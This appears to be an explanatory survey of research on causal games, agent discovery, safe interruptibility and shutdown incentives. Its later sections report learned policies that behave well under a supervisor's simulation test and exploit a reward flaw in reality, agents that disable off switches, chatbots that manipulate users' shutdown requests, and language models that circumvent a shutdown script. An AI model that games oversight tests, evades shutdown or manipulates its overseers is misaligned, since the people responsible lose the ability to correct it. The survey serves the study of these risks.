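An analyst can find these arrows by d-separation, without solving the game. Starting from a graph with no arrows between rules, she draws an arrow from a rule to a policy if the rule's node is d-connected to the agent's utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's observations. She also draws one if the rule's node is d-connected to the observations, because an optimal policy can prescribe anything for situations that never arise. If no workers were lazy, for example, all plans for lazy workers would be equally good, so the share of hard workers also has an arrow into the worker's policy.

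The worker's policy and the firm's policy each depend on the other, so their arrows form a cycle. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. When half of all workers are hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, nobody studies, the firm hires applicants without degrees, and the average worker's payoff is 5. In the second, everyone studies because the firm prefers graduates, and the average payoff is 3.5. In the third, half the hard workers and none of the lazy ones study, and the average payoff is 4. A question about an intervention can therefore have several correct answers.

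Arrows between rules violate modularity, because changing one rule now changes another. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. A mechanised graph handles it by including the dependence in the model. The analyst then needs to assume only that the agent keeps choosing policies in the same way, not that its policy stays the same when its surroundings change. Hammond and colleagues let the analyst specify how the agent chooses, so the framework also covers an agent that settles for a nearly optimal policy. They do assume that every agent knows the true values of the other rules.

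With these nodes in place, the analyst models an unanticipated intervention as a change to an ordinary variable and an anticipated one as a change to a rule. Suppose nobody studies, and the firm hires applicants without degrees and rejects the few graduates it sees. A new law then makes everyone go to university. If the firm doesn't know about the law, the analyst sets the worker's decision to "study" and leaves the firm's policy alone. The firm rejects everyone, and the average worker gets −1.5. If the firm does know, the analyst sets the worker's policy to "always study", and the firm's policy responds through the arrow between the two policies. The firm can no longer learn anything about an applicant from a degree, but half of all applicants are still hard-working, so it hires everyone and the average worker gets 3.5. The distinction depends on what the firm knows, so even a ten-year-old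 law would be unanticipated if the people who built the hiring system had never heard of it.

### When only some of the agents know

In these examples, either every agent can adapt to an intervention or none can. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to know about some interventions and not others. Agents who don't know about an intervention choose their policies in the original game. The analyst fixes those policies, makes the intervention, and then lets the informed agents respond.

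For example, suppose half of all workers are hard-working, nobody studies and the firm hires everyone. The share of hard workers then falls to a fifth. The outcome depends on who knows about it:

| Who knows | Who studies | Whom the firm hires | Average worker's payoff | Firm's payoff per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | Everyone | 5 | −1 |
| Only the workers | Nobody | Everyone | 5 | −1 |
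| Only the firm | Nobody | Nobody | 0 | −0.2 |
| Both | All hard workers and half the lazy ones | 40% of graduates and nobody else | 0.2 | −0.2 |

When only the firm knows, it stops hiring, because only a fifth of workers are hard-working and it needs at least a third. When both know, hard workers study to distinguish themselves and some lazy workers copy them. Exactly a third of graduates are then hard-working, so the firm doesn't mind whether it hires them. If it hires 40 per cent of them, a degree is worth 1 to a hard worker and 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0 to a lazy worker, who therefore doesn't mind whether she studies. In another equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm hires nobody, and the payoffs are the same as when only the firm knows.

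The workers' knowledge can make a difference only if the firm also knows. As long as there are some workers of each type, the workers' best policy depends on the share of hard workers only through the firm's policy. To predict whether an AI agent will adapt to a change, an analyst therefore needs to consider what the agent knows and what the people and systems around it know.

An agent can also adapt to an intervention that never takes effect. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Normally both defect and serve four years in total. Suppose the authorities tell Alice that both prisoners will go free if both cooperate, then withdraw the offer before Bob chooses.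 Alice now has two equilibria to choose from, and if she chooses at random and Bob defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years. An overseer's threat can also shape an agent's policy even if she does not intend to carry it out.

Commitment is an intervention on an agent's own policy, and its value can depend entirely on whether others anticipate it. In another of their examples, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right:

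| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Leader 2, follower 1 | Leader 4, follower 0 |
| **Bottom** | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 3, follower 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader does better by playing top, so without commitment the follower chooses left and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower stays with left and the leader gets only 1. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its payoffs give 1.) The public commitment helps the leader because the follower knows about it. Decision theories differ on whether an agent should choose an action for this kind of reason, and mechanised graphs can help to tell those theories apart.

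### Four primitive interventions

Mishra and colleagues build all interventions in such games from four basic operations:

- **Changing an ordinary variable**, by fixing its value or giving it new probabilities or parents.
- **Changing a rule node**, which includes changing how an agent chooses its policy.
- **Adding an ordinary variable.**
- **Removing an ordinary variable.**

They prove that this set is sound, meaning that each operation is a causal intervention, and complete, meaning that some combination of the four can produce any causal intervention. The completeness result is weaker than it sounds, because they define an intervention as anything that turns one game's set of possible outcome distributions into another's. They prove it by replacing the old game entirely. They add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one and specify how the agents now choose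 their policies.

The theorem guarantees that an analyst will never need a fifth operation, but a given combination may be impossible to carry out in practice or may affect other parts of the system unintentionally. An analyst can easily describe a fat-handed intervention with these operations once she knows its side effects.

A second theorem shows that, whichever interventions each agent knows about, the analyst can make and undo them in an order that lets each agent choose its policy when the game matches that agent's beliefs. An agent either knows about an intervention or doesn't, so the analyst needs extra nodes to represent partial knowledge. For example, a coding agent may know that the company checks one task in ten without knowing which ones. The analyst would add a chance node for whether the company checks the current task, so that the agent can anticipate the checking rule but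 not the individual check.

The paper's result about side effects is more useful to a designer. Changing an ordinary variable can remove an arrow between rules. For instance, if the hiring system can no longer see degrees, the firm's best policy stops depending on the workers' policy. A designer who wants to remove such a dependence can use the graph to find the smallest set of variables to change.

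### Agents as systems that adapt

So far the analyst has had to know in advance which parts of a system are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead uses adaptation to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

One example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the intended way only a quarter of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice will aim left in order to slip right. By contrast, a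 rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may reduce the flow as well as any plug could, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether the analyst includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training has ended.

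When an AI system can read about changes to its surroundings, whether it anticipates an intervention can depend on which of two defensible definitions of "policy" the analyst uses. Suppose an assistant learns from a notice that the delete command now only archives files, and starts to use it more freely. If "policy" means the network's weights, the policy is the same as before, the notice is just another observation, and the change to the command is unanticipated. If it means the assistant's current plan for using commands, the policy has changed and the change to the command is anticipated.

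Kenton and colleagues find agents by experiment. They vary one node at a time, including the nodes for rules, while holding all the others except one fixed. If the remaining node changes, they draw an arrow to it from the node they varied. They then look for arrows between rules that show what an agent wants. The mouse's policy responds to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop responding if the mouse's position didn't affect whether it gets the cheese. By contrast, the policy responds to where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on getting it, and this response would stop if the mouse's decisions no longer had any effect. An arrow that passes both tests leads from the rule for a utility to the rule for a decision.

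This procedure provably finds the right diagram if the experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function, every agent plays optimally in every situation and breaks ties consistently, and the agents have separate objectives. When a human and a robot share one objective, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. Ruling out an arrow takes more experiments than finding one, because the arrow might appear only under one particular setting of the other variables. Safety arguments depend on certain arrows being absent, so they require these additional experiments.

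### A hidden route in the recommender

Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks was supposed to remove its incentive to change users' opinions. Using mechanised graphs, Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it does depends on where the predictions come from.

Suppose the company trains its click model on past records of users' original opinions, the posts they saw and the clicks that followed. Some of those users changed their minds before they clicked, so the recorded click rate for users who started out moderate is 0.58 after polarising posts and 0.46 after neutral ones. The model learns these figures, and a recommender that maximises predicted clicks goes back to showing polarising posts. If posts didn't change users' opinions, the model would learn different figures and the recommender would have no reason to prefer polarising posts.

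The ordinary diagram is the same regardless of how the company obtained the click model, and it has no path by which the recommender could benefit from changing users' opinions. In the mechanised graph, an arrow leads from the rule for users' later opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and a second arrow leads from that rule to the recommender's policy. Everitt's group probably had a different source of predictions in mind, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, but the diagram doesn't show this.

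Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust graphical incentive analysis only if no arrows enter the rules for variables other than decisions. Actor-critic training can break this condition too. The condition substantially restricts incentive claims. An analyst can check it only if she knows how each part of the system came about, and many parts of a modern AI system are trained on data that earlier systems helped produce.

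### How the mouse finds out

The discovery procedure needs someone to change the ice and the cheese, and the mouse has to learn about the changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same grid repeatedly. To change a rule, the experimenter makes the change in every trial, so the mouse can learn from experience. To make an unanticipated intervention, she waits until the mouse has finished learning and changes something in a single trial.

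A mouse that learns from experience can fall between these two cases. Suppose that after each trial the mouse sees where the cheese was, and that it always heads for the side where it has seen cheese more often. After 100 trials it has seen cheese on the right about 90 times and on the left about 10 times. The experimenter then swaps the probabilities. The right side's lead of 80 shrinks by an average of 0.8 per trial, so the mouse keeps heading right for about another 100 trials, getting the cheese 30 per cent of the time. Then it switches to the left and gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. This single change works like an unanticipated intervention for about the first 100 trials and like an anticipated one after that.

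In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it. On this view, the arrows should run from what happens in each trial to the beliefs in the mouse's brain, rather than directly from one rule to another. An appendix to the paper has an answer, which uses the example of a learner that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. The rule for rewards affects today's reward, which affects tomorrow's policy. If the analyst leaves out the individual rewards, an arrow from the reward rule to the policy remains. This arrow summarizes a learning process, so it's accurate only once that process has settled down.

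The same critic argued that agents capable of reflection, including humans, can change their policy after a single event, and that other agents can take this into account. This is a more serious problem for the analysis of current AI agents, because one message can change how they approach a whole task. An analyst can treat the agent's reaction to such messages as part of its policy, but must then include the messages in the diagram.

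Another critic doubted that the procedure could identify agents in the physical world, because someone first has to decide which variables count as rules, such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors agreed that the method relies on this division, and again pointed to the appendix, where the division comes from repeating the same game. He thought that evolution had, in a sense, decided on the reflex, since humans would have evolved different reflexes in a different world. Asked about the cost of the experiments, he said that the work's main value is conceptual and that the experiments only need to be possible in principle. The critic who had raised the problem of slipping replied that the paper often refers to empirical data and real systems.

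The author's answer is good enough for defining agents and incentives, which requires only setting interventions. It doesn't help a company find out whether an arrow is missing from a system it is about to deploy. The company would have to run the experiments, and the experimenter would then be part of the agent's surroundings too. An AI agent that recognised the experiment might deliberately not adapt. The experimenter would then find no arrow into the agent's policy and might conclude that the agent was as harmless as the rock.

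### What an adaptable agent has to know

An agent can't adapt well to an intervention unless it has some idea of the consequences. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well enough to a large enough range of interventions. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

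The barometer from earlier can illustrate the method. Suppose an agent has to decide, without seeing the barometer, whether to cancel a boat trip, and cancelling is best if the chance of a storm is above 50 per cent. Storms normally occur on 31 per cent of days. The experimenter tells the agent that she will create a storm with probability λ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of a storm is then

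λ + (1 − λ) × 0.31

which reaches 50 per cent when λ is about 0.275. If she sees the agent start to cancel at that point, she can work backwards to the figure of 31 per cent. She then says that she will also set the needle to low. The agent still switches at 0.275, so its choices reflect the fact that moving the needle doesn't cause storms. But if she says that she will set the air pressure itself to low, the chance of a storm is 80 per cent and the agent cancels straight away. She would have to offer to prevent 37.5 per cent of storms before it would sail. An agent that had learned only that low needles go with storms would get the needle case wrong.

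If the agent always chooses optimally, this method recovers the exact causal model of everything that affects its utility, for almost all decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the errors in the recovered model are at most roughly proportional to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with the right causal model has the information it needs to adapt optimally.

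These results assume that the agent has a policy suited to each intervention, as if someone had told it what would change. The theorem therefore concerns anticipated interventions, and doesn't imply that the agent would notice an unannounced one. The interventions used to recover the model are "local", meaning that a variable's new value can depend on its old value but not on any other variable in the model. An overseer who halts tasks because they look hazardous doesn't intervene locally, because the decision to halt depends on another variable, how hazardous the task looks.

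The theorem also requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything else its utility depends on. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a coding agent that changes files it will use later does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect utility through the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act on their environment, but vary the agent's goals instead of the environment's rules. A goal here is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. From the agent's choices between goals, an experimenter can estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error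 of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An experimenter can offer the agent a choice between making an action succeed at most k times in n tries and making it succeed more than k times. From the value of k at which the agent's choice changes, she can roughly estimate how likely the action is to succeed. If the agent is within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, she can recover the mouse's 75 per cent chance of going the right way to within about 6.5 percentage points. She can learn nothing this way from an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results.

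The theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can see the environment's full state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes the second assumption. Neither result requires anyone to tell the agent about an intervention. If an overseer follows a fixed rule for halting tasks, a halt is one of the things that can follow an action, so an agent that is good enough at long tasks must have learned roughly how often she halts them. The designer therefore can't entirely decide whether an intervention counts as anticipated.

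An agent may still know little about rare interventions. If the overseer blocks one action in 10,000, the same formula allows an error of about 0.15 percentage points, which is fifteen times the true probability. An agent could therefore perform this well with a model in which she never blocks anything. But it might know about her from another source, such as a description of the company's safety procedures in its training data.

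### What changes the rules

In Hammond and colleagues' graphs, the only rules with causes are the agents' policies. The analyst changes the share of hard workers from a half to a fifth, and the model includes no cause for the change. Perhaps hard workers left the area because the firm was hiring everyone. The share would then depend on the firm's policy, and a firm that knew this might have hired differently from the start.

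Kenton and colleagues do allow arrows into other rules, as in the click model example. An analyst can also make the overseer an agent, so that her rule for halting tasks becomes a policy that responds to the AI agent's policy. But her objective then needs a rule too, and so does the company's process for setting it. An intervention can replace even the assumption that agents choose best responses, and nothing in the graph would cause that intervention.

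The company that checks one coding task in ten will probably change that rate eventually. If it catches a lot of cheating, it may start checking half the tasks. A mechanised graph in which the rate has no parents can show the agent's best policy at each rate, but not which rate the company will choose after seeing how the agent behaves.

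## Overseers whose interventions depend on the agent

An overseer may respond to the task, for example by halting it if it is hazardous, or to the agent's policy, for example by testing the agent in a simulation and letting it act in the real world only if it passes. When she responds to the policy, it is one of the causes of her interventions, and training may in turn adapt the policy to them, depending on the learning algorithm. Researchers first noticed this in simple agents that people interrupt during training.

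### Interruptions that change the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, its owner has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, working outside earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner still wants the boxes brought in, but by protecting the robot from the rain she has also changed the task it learns.

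Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses a button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, and then returns to its own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

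They warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, though seemingly simpler, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a shortcut earns a robot 10 half the time and ends in a crash worth −10 the other half, while the safe route always earns 4. An overseer stops the robot before 90 per cent of the crashes. After 100 attempts at the shortcut, deleting the interrupted ones leaves 50 successes and 5 crashes, so the shortcut appears to be worth about 8.2 on average when it is worth 0.

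Their definition also lets some interruptions fail, at least early in training. If the operator always stopped the agent from trying some action, the agent could never learn that action's consequences. The probability that pressing the button takes effect therefore starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time.

Under these conditions, Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not, but a small change makes it so. They also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly among policies could be safely interruptible.

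### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

In that framework, the chance of an interruption depends on what has happened so far. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) let that chance depend on the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't arisen. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

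In their extension, the modified-action Markov decision process, the agent may end up carrying out a different action from the one its policy chose. The rule for overrides is

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy gives to a. An overseer who forbids certain actions reduces their probability to 0. If an overseer examines the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if she is satisfied, the executed action depends on much more than the policy's choice in the current state. The same formula covers a robot with a damaged motor, whose movements also differ from the ones its policy chose.

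Langlois and Everitt add P_A to an influence diagram as a chance node and treat the policy as the decision. They distinguish two incentives to get around overrides. An agent with an adversarial state incentive gains by steering towards states where overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive gains from a policy that doesn't provoke an override, such as one that looks harmless when the overseer inspects it. Both require a response incentive on P_A, because a policy that stays the same under every override rule can't be an attempt to avoid any of them.

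### Four learning rules and one supervisor

In the main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. It gets the task it chose 90 per cent of the time and the other task otherwise. In either task, it can do what the designer intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulated task, doing what the designer intended earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In the real task, these rewards are 2 and 3. Aborting earns −3. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there.

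An agent that chose the real task and always behaved as intended would earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average. None of the four learning rules that Langlois and Everitt tested produced this policy.

**Q-learning** keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, it moves the entry for the action the agent carried out towards

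R(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. When the supervisor forces an abort, the −3 therefore goes into the entry for aborting. The entry for exploiting the real task changes only when the agent actually exploits it, which gives a reward of 3. Overrides affect how often the algorithm updates each entry, but not the value the entry approaches, because P_A doesn't appear in the formula. The resulting policy is the one that would be best without a supervisor.

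According to this table, choosing the real task is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but the agent actually gets 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. It can keep making this mistake because it takes a random action 10 per cent of the time during training. These random actions let it pass the supervisor's test by chance in about 7 per cent of cases, often enough to learn the reward for exploiting the real task.

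**Virtual Sarsa** replaces the best next action in the formula with the action the agent's policy would choose if nobody interfered. This change made Sarsa safely interruptible. Over time the policy comes to choose the best action in each state, so virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

**Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that the agent actually carries out. In the real task this is a forced abort, so choosing reality is worth −2.6. Choosing the simulation is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the agent chooses the simulation. Once there, it compares 1 for exploiting the flaw with 0 for completing the task, ignoring how its choice affects the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not for any that its current choice provokes. It therefore has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

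**Direct reward maximisation** compares whole policies by the total reward they receive, which includes every effect of the supervisor. Both adversarial incentives are present. Langlois and Everitt used an evolution strategy, an algorithm that tries variations on a policy and favours those that score well. It found a policy that completes the task when in simulation and exploits the flaw when in reality.

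Each algorithm was trained for 10 million steps in each of 100 runs, and all runs of the same algorithm produced the same policy. The average returns below follow from the rewards and the 90 per cent chance of getting the chosen task.

| Learning rule | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
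| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa happened to start with the intended policy because of how they broke ties, and further training made them earn less reward. The evolution strategy needed far more data than the others to find its policy.

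An overseer might still prefer the agents with the lowest returns. The Q-learning agent exploits the flaw in front of the supervisor, so she learns that the reward function needs fixing. The evolution strategy's policy passes her test but exploits the flaw outside it, which Langlois and Everitt compare to the "treacherous turn" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about. The policy does not reason about tests. It is a small table of probabilities, which the search kept because it scored best.

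### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used adapted versions of two gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In a gridworld, an agent crosses a small grid of squares to reach a goal. In one of the two, a supervisor may stop the agent partway for the rest of the episode, unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action, usually one that leads away from the goal, replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time.

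Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. In some runs, virtual Sarsa wavered over the switch, which the paper attributes to unstable training. A designer would want the agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky, but no algorithm did both, because each one either accounted for overrides in both cases or ignored them in both. If a drunk agent chooses to go right and stumbles left, Q-learning records the result under "left". Its value estimate for going right stays the same, so its estimates don't reflect the harm from drinking.

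The designer can correct this by changing what the algorithm records. If it stores each result under the action the agent chose, rather than the one executed, "right" usually leads somewhere else after the whisky. Q-learning then treats drunkenness as part of the environment and avoids the whisky. When the supervisor uses the off switch, the designer can keep recording the executed action so that the agent still ignores the supervisor. But she has to know in advance which overrides the agent should learn about. The method also works only if an override depends solely on the current state and the policy's choice in it, which rules out a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states.

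### Which causal structure to draw

The four algorithms faced the same supervisor in the same environment, so a diagram of that environment isn't enough to predict their incentives. Langlois and Everitt instead draw the causal structure that each algorithm optimises. For the evolution strategy, this is the true structure, with an arrow from P_A to every action. For Q-learning, it is a structure in which actions follow directly from the policy and P_A has no effect on them. The Q-learning diagram misdescribes the experiment, but it correctly implies that Q-learning has no incentive to get around the supervisor.

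An analyst who used the true structure to analyze Q-learning would wrongly expect it to disable its off switch. Using Q-learning's diagram for the evolution strategy would be more dangerous, because the analyst would rule out an incentive that exists.

This complicates the distinction between anticipated and unanticipated interventions. The Q-learning agent encountered the supervisor throughout 10 million steps of training, but it learned the same policy it would have learned without her. An intervention that an agent experiences in training is anticipated only if the learning rule lets that experience change the policy.

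"What the algorithm optimises" can be ambiguous, as it was in actor-critic training. Carey finds the same ambiguity in a Q-learner whose action affects both its reward and the future state. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the future state if the analyst draws an agent that maximises reward, but not if the agent she draws is only the component that picks the action with the highest table entry. Both diagrams describe the same machine, so for a safety argument she should draw what the whole training process optimises.

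A supervisor who inspects policies can also create a connection that a diagram of events would miss. In a single episode, the agent performs either the simulated task or the real one, so an action in one can't cause anything in the other. But what the agent would do in simulation determines whether the supervisor aborts the real task. Carey makes the general point that when another player observes and responds to an agent's policy, incentives can arise that the single-agent criteria would rule out. The analyst has to include an arrow from the policy itself to the supervisor's decision. (Such a supervisor is also an accurate predictor of the agent, a situation about which decision theories disagree.)

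### An objective with no solution

Some overrides leave empirical Sarsa with no policy that satisfies its objective. Langlois and Everitt prove this with a repeated choice among three actions. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and brings the agent back to the same choice, with future rewards counting for 90 per cent of their value. The overseer intervenes only if the policy is certain to choose action 3, and she then imposes action 2.

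To satisfy the objective, a policy must always choose the action with the highest value, given the overrides that the policy itself provokes. If it always chooses action 1, the overseer doesn't intervene. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the policy should switch to it. But if it always chooses action 3, the overseer intervenes at the next choice. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the policy should switch back. Choosing at random between the two doesn't satisfy the objective either. As long as there is any chance of action 1, the overseer doesn't intervene and action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should choose action 3 every time.

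Q-learning's objective does have a solution here, which values action 3 at 10 and always chooses it. The overseer then intervenes on every choice, so the agent earns −2 each time. Under direct reward maximisation, no policy is exactly optimal, because the return rises towards 10 as the probability of action 3 approaches 1 but drops to −2 when the probability equals 1. A policy that chooses action 3 in 99 per cent of cases earns about 9.3.

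Definitions that refer to every optimal policy can't describe an agent in this position, so an analyst has to check that the learning rule has a solution before applying them to an overseer who reacts to the policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that empirical Sarsa converges when a solution exists, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its policy gradually comes to favour the best actions.

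### Keeping the human's judgement sound

The supervisor in these experiments follows a fixed rule, so an agent may avoid triggering the rule but can't make her worse at judging whether to step in. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study agents that can impair a human's judgment in this way. In their model, which Carey's thesis calls a shutdown game, the agent makes a decision that may influence a human. The human then decides whether to request shutdown (H = 0). The agent makes a second decision, which affects whether it shuts down (S = 0), and the result determines the human's utility.

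In their example, a chatbot's conversation has a utility of 1 for half its users and −1 for the other half, and shutting down gives 0. Users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them, unless it has manipulated them, in which case they ask exactly when the conversation is good for them. A chatbot that obeys its users without manipulating them gives an average utility of 0.5. One that manipulates them and then obeys gives −0.5, which is worse than the 0 they would get from a chatbot that never shut down. Obedience is therefore harmful if the agent has corrupted the judgement behind the request.

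Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is at least 0 if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so the agent always shuts down if the human asks it to.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution.** The expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0.

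The proof divides the situations the human might observe into two groups. In the first, shutting down would be better than continuing, so a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as she would if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would give her at least 0 on average.

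The definition of obedience needs the do-operator because an agent could persuade its users never to request shutdown. It would then have a perfect record of obedience, even if it would have ignored a request. Caution excludes agents that make themselves indispensable. For example, if an agent took control of an electricity network, shutting it down might do so much harm that even a vigilant human would let it continue.

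Vigilance is a joint property of the human and the agent. An agent that is safe with an expert who reads its logs might be unsafe with a tired colleague who doesn't. A human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, but she gets no use from the agent. The more a human knows about what the agent will do, the fewer unnecessary requests she has to make to stay vigilant.

An agent could also manipulate its users and then do the opposite of what they ask. In the chatbot example, this again gives an average utility of 0.5, because the two reversals cancel out. But if the human's values change so that she cares only about the chatbot obeying her, the same policy gives −1, while shutting down would give 0. Carey and Everitt show that an agent is certain to do at least as well as shutting down if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This guarantee covers every change in the human's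 values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

Some methods try to make an agent indifferent to whether the human requests shutdown. One of them, causal indifference, chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

R_N is the reward for the agent's ordinary task and R_S is the reward for shutting down. Because the formula sets the shutdown request from outside, the agent can't score better by influencing it. The agent still has reason to prepare both for being asked to shut down and for not being asked, so it won't create other agents that refuse to shut down.

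But an agent with no reason to influence the human's request also has no reason to keep her informed. For example, a coding agent might lose a minute by reporting a fault and gain nothing, so the human may let it continue because she doesn't know about the fault. To prove that causal indifference is safe, Carey and Everitt have to assume that it leaves the human vigilant. They class safe interruptibility as a related method. Q-learning has the same weakness, since it could still block an overseer's camera as a side effect.

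A designer could instead require vigilance directly, but the definition of vigilance refers to the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could train the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and tools that detect deception by examining a network's internals. In 2024, Carey still listed a theory of how to assure vigilance as future work.

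### Evidence from large language models

The experiments on modified actions date from 2021 and used agents with only a few states. Developers now largely use policy-gradient methods to train language models by reinforcement. These methods adjust a network's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. An appendix to the 2021 paper tests an early one, REINFORCE, alongside other algorithms. The agent chooses among actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and an override favours whichever actions its policy makes unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst action and received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning always chose the best action and received −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two best actions and received −0.54. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms and leave an exact explanation to later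 work, so their classification doesn't show how a language model will adapt to an overseer.

Language models can adapt to interruptions that reduce their reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a training method that cuts off any response above a certain length and gives it zero reward. The limit gets stricter as training continues, and the model learns to shorten its reasoning, as direct reward maximisation would predict. This is an easy case, though, because the designer deliberately put the interruption into the reward.

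Tests of finished models show that the wording of instructions can greatly affect whether the models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The three most capable models got around the script and answered more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

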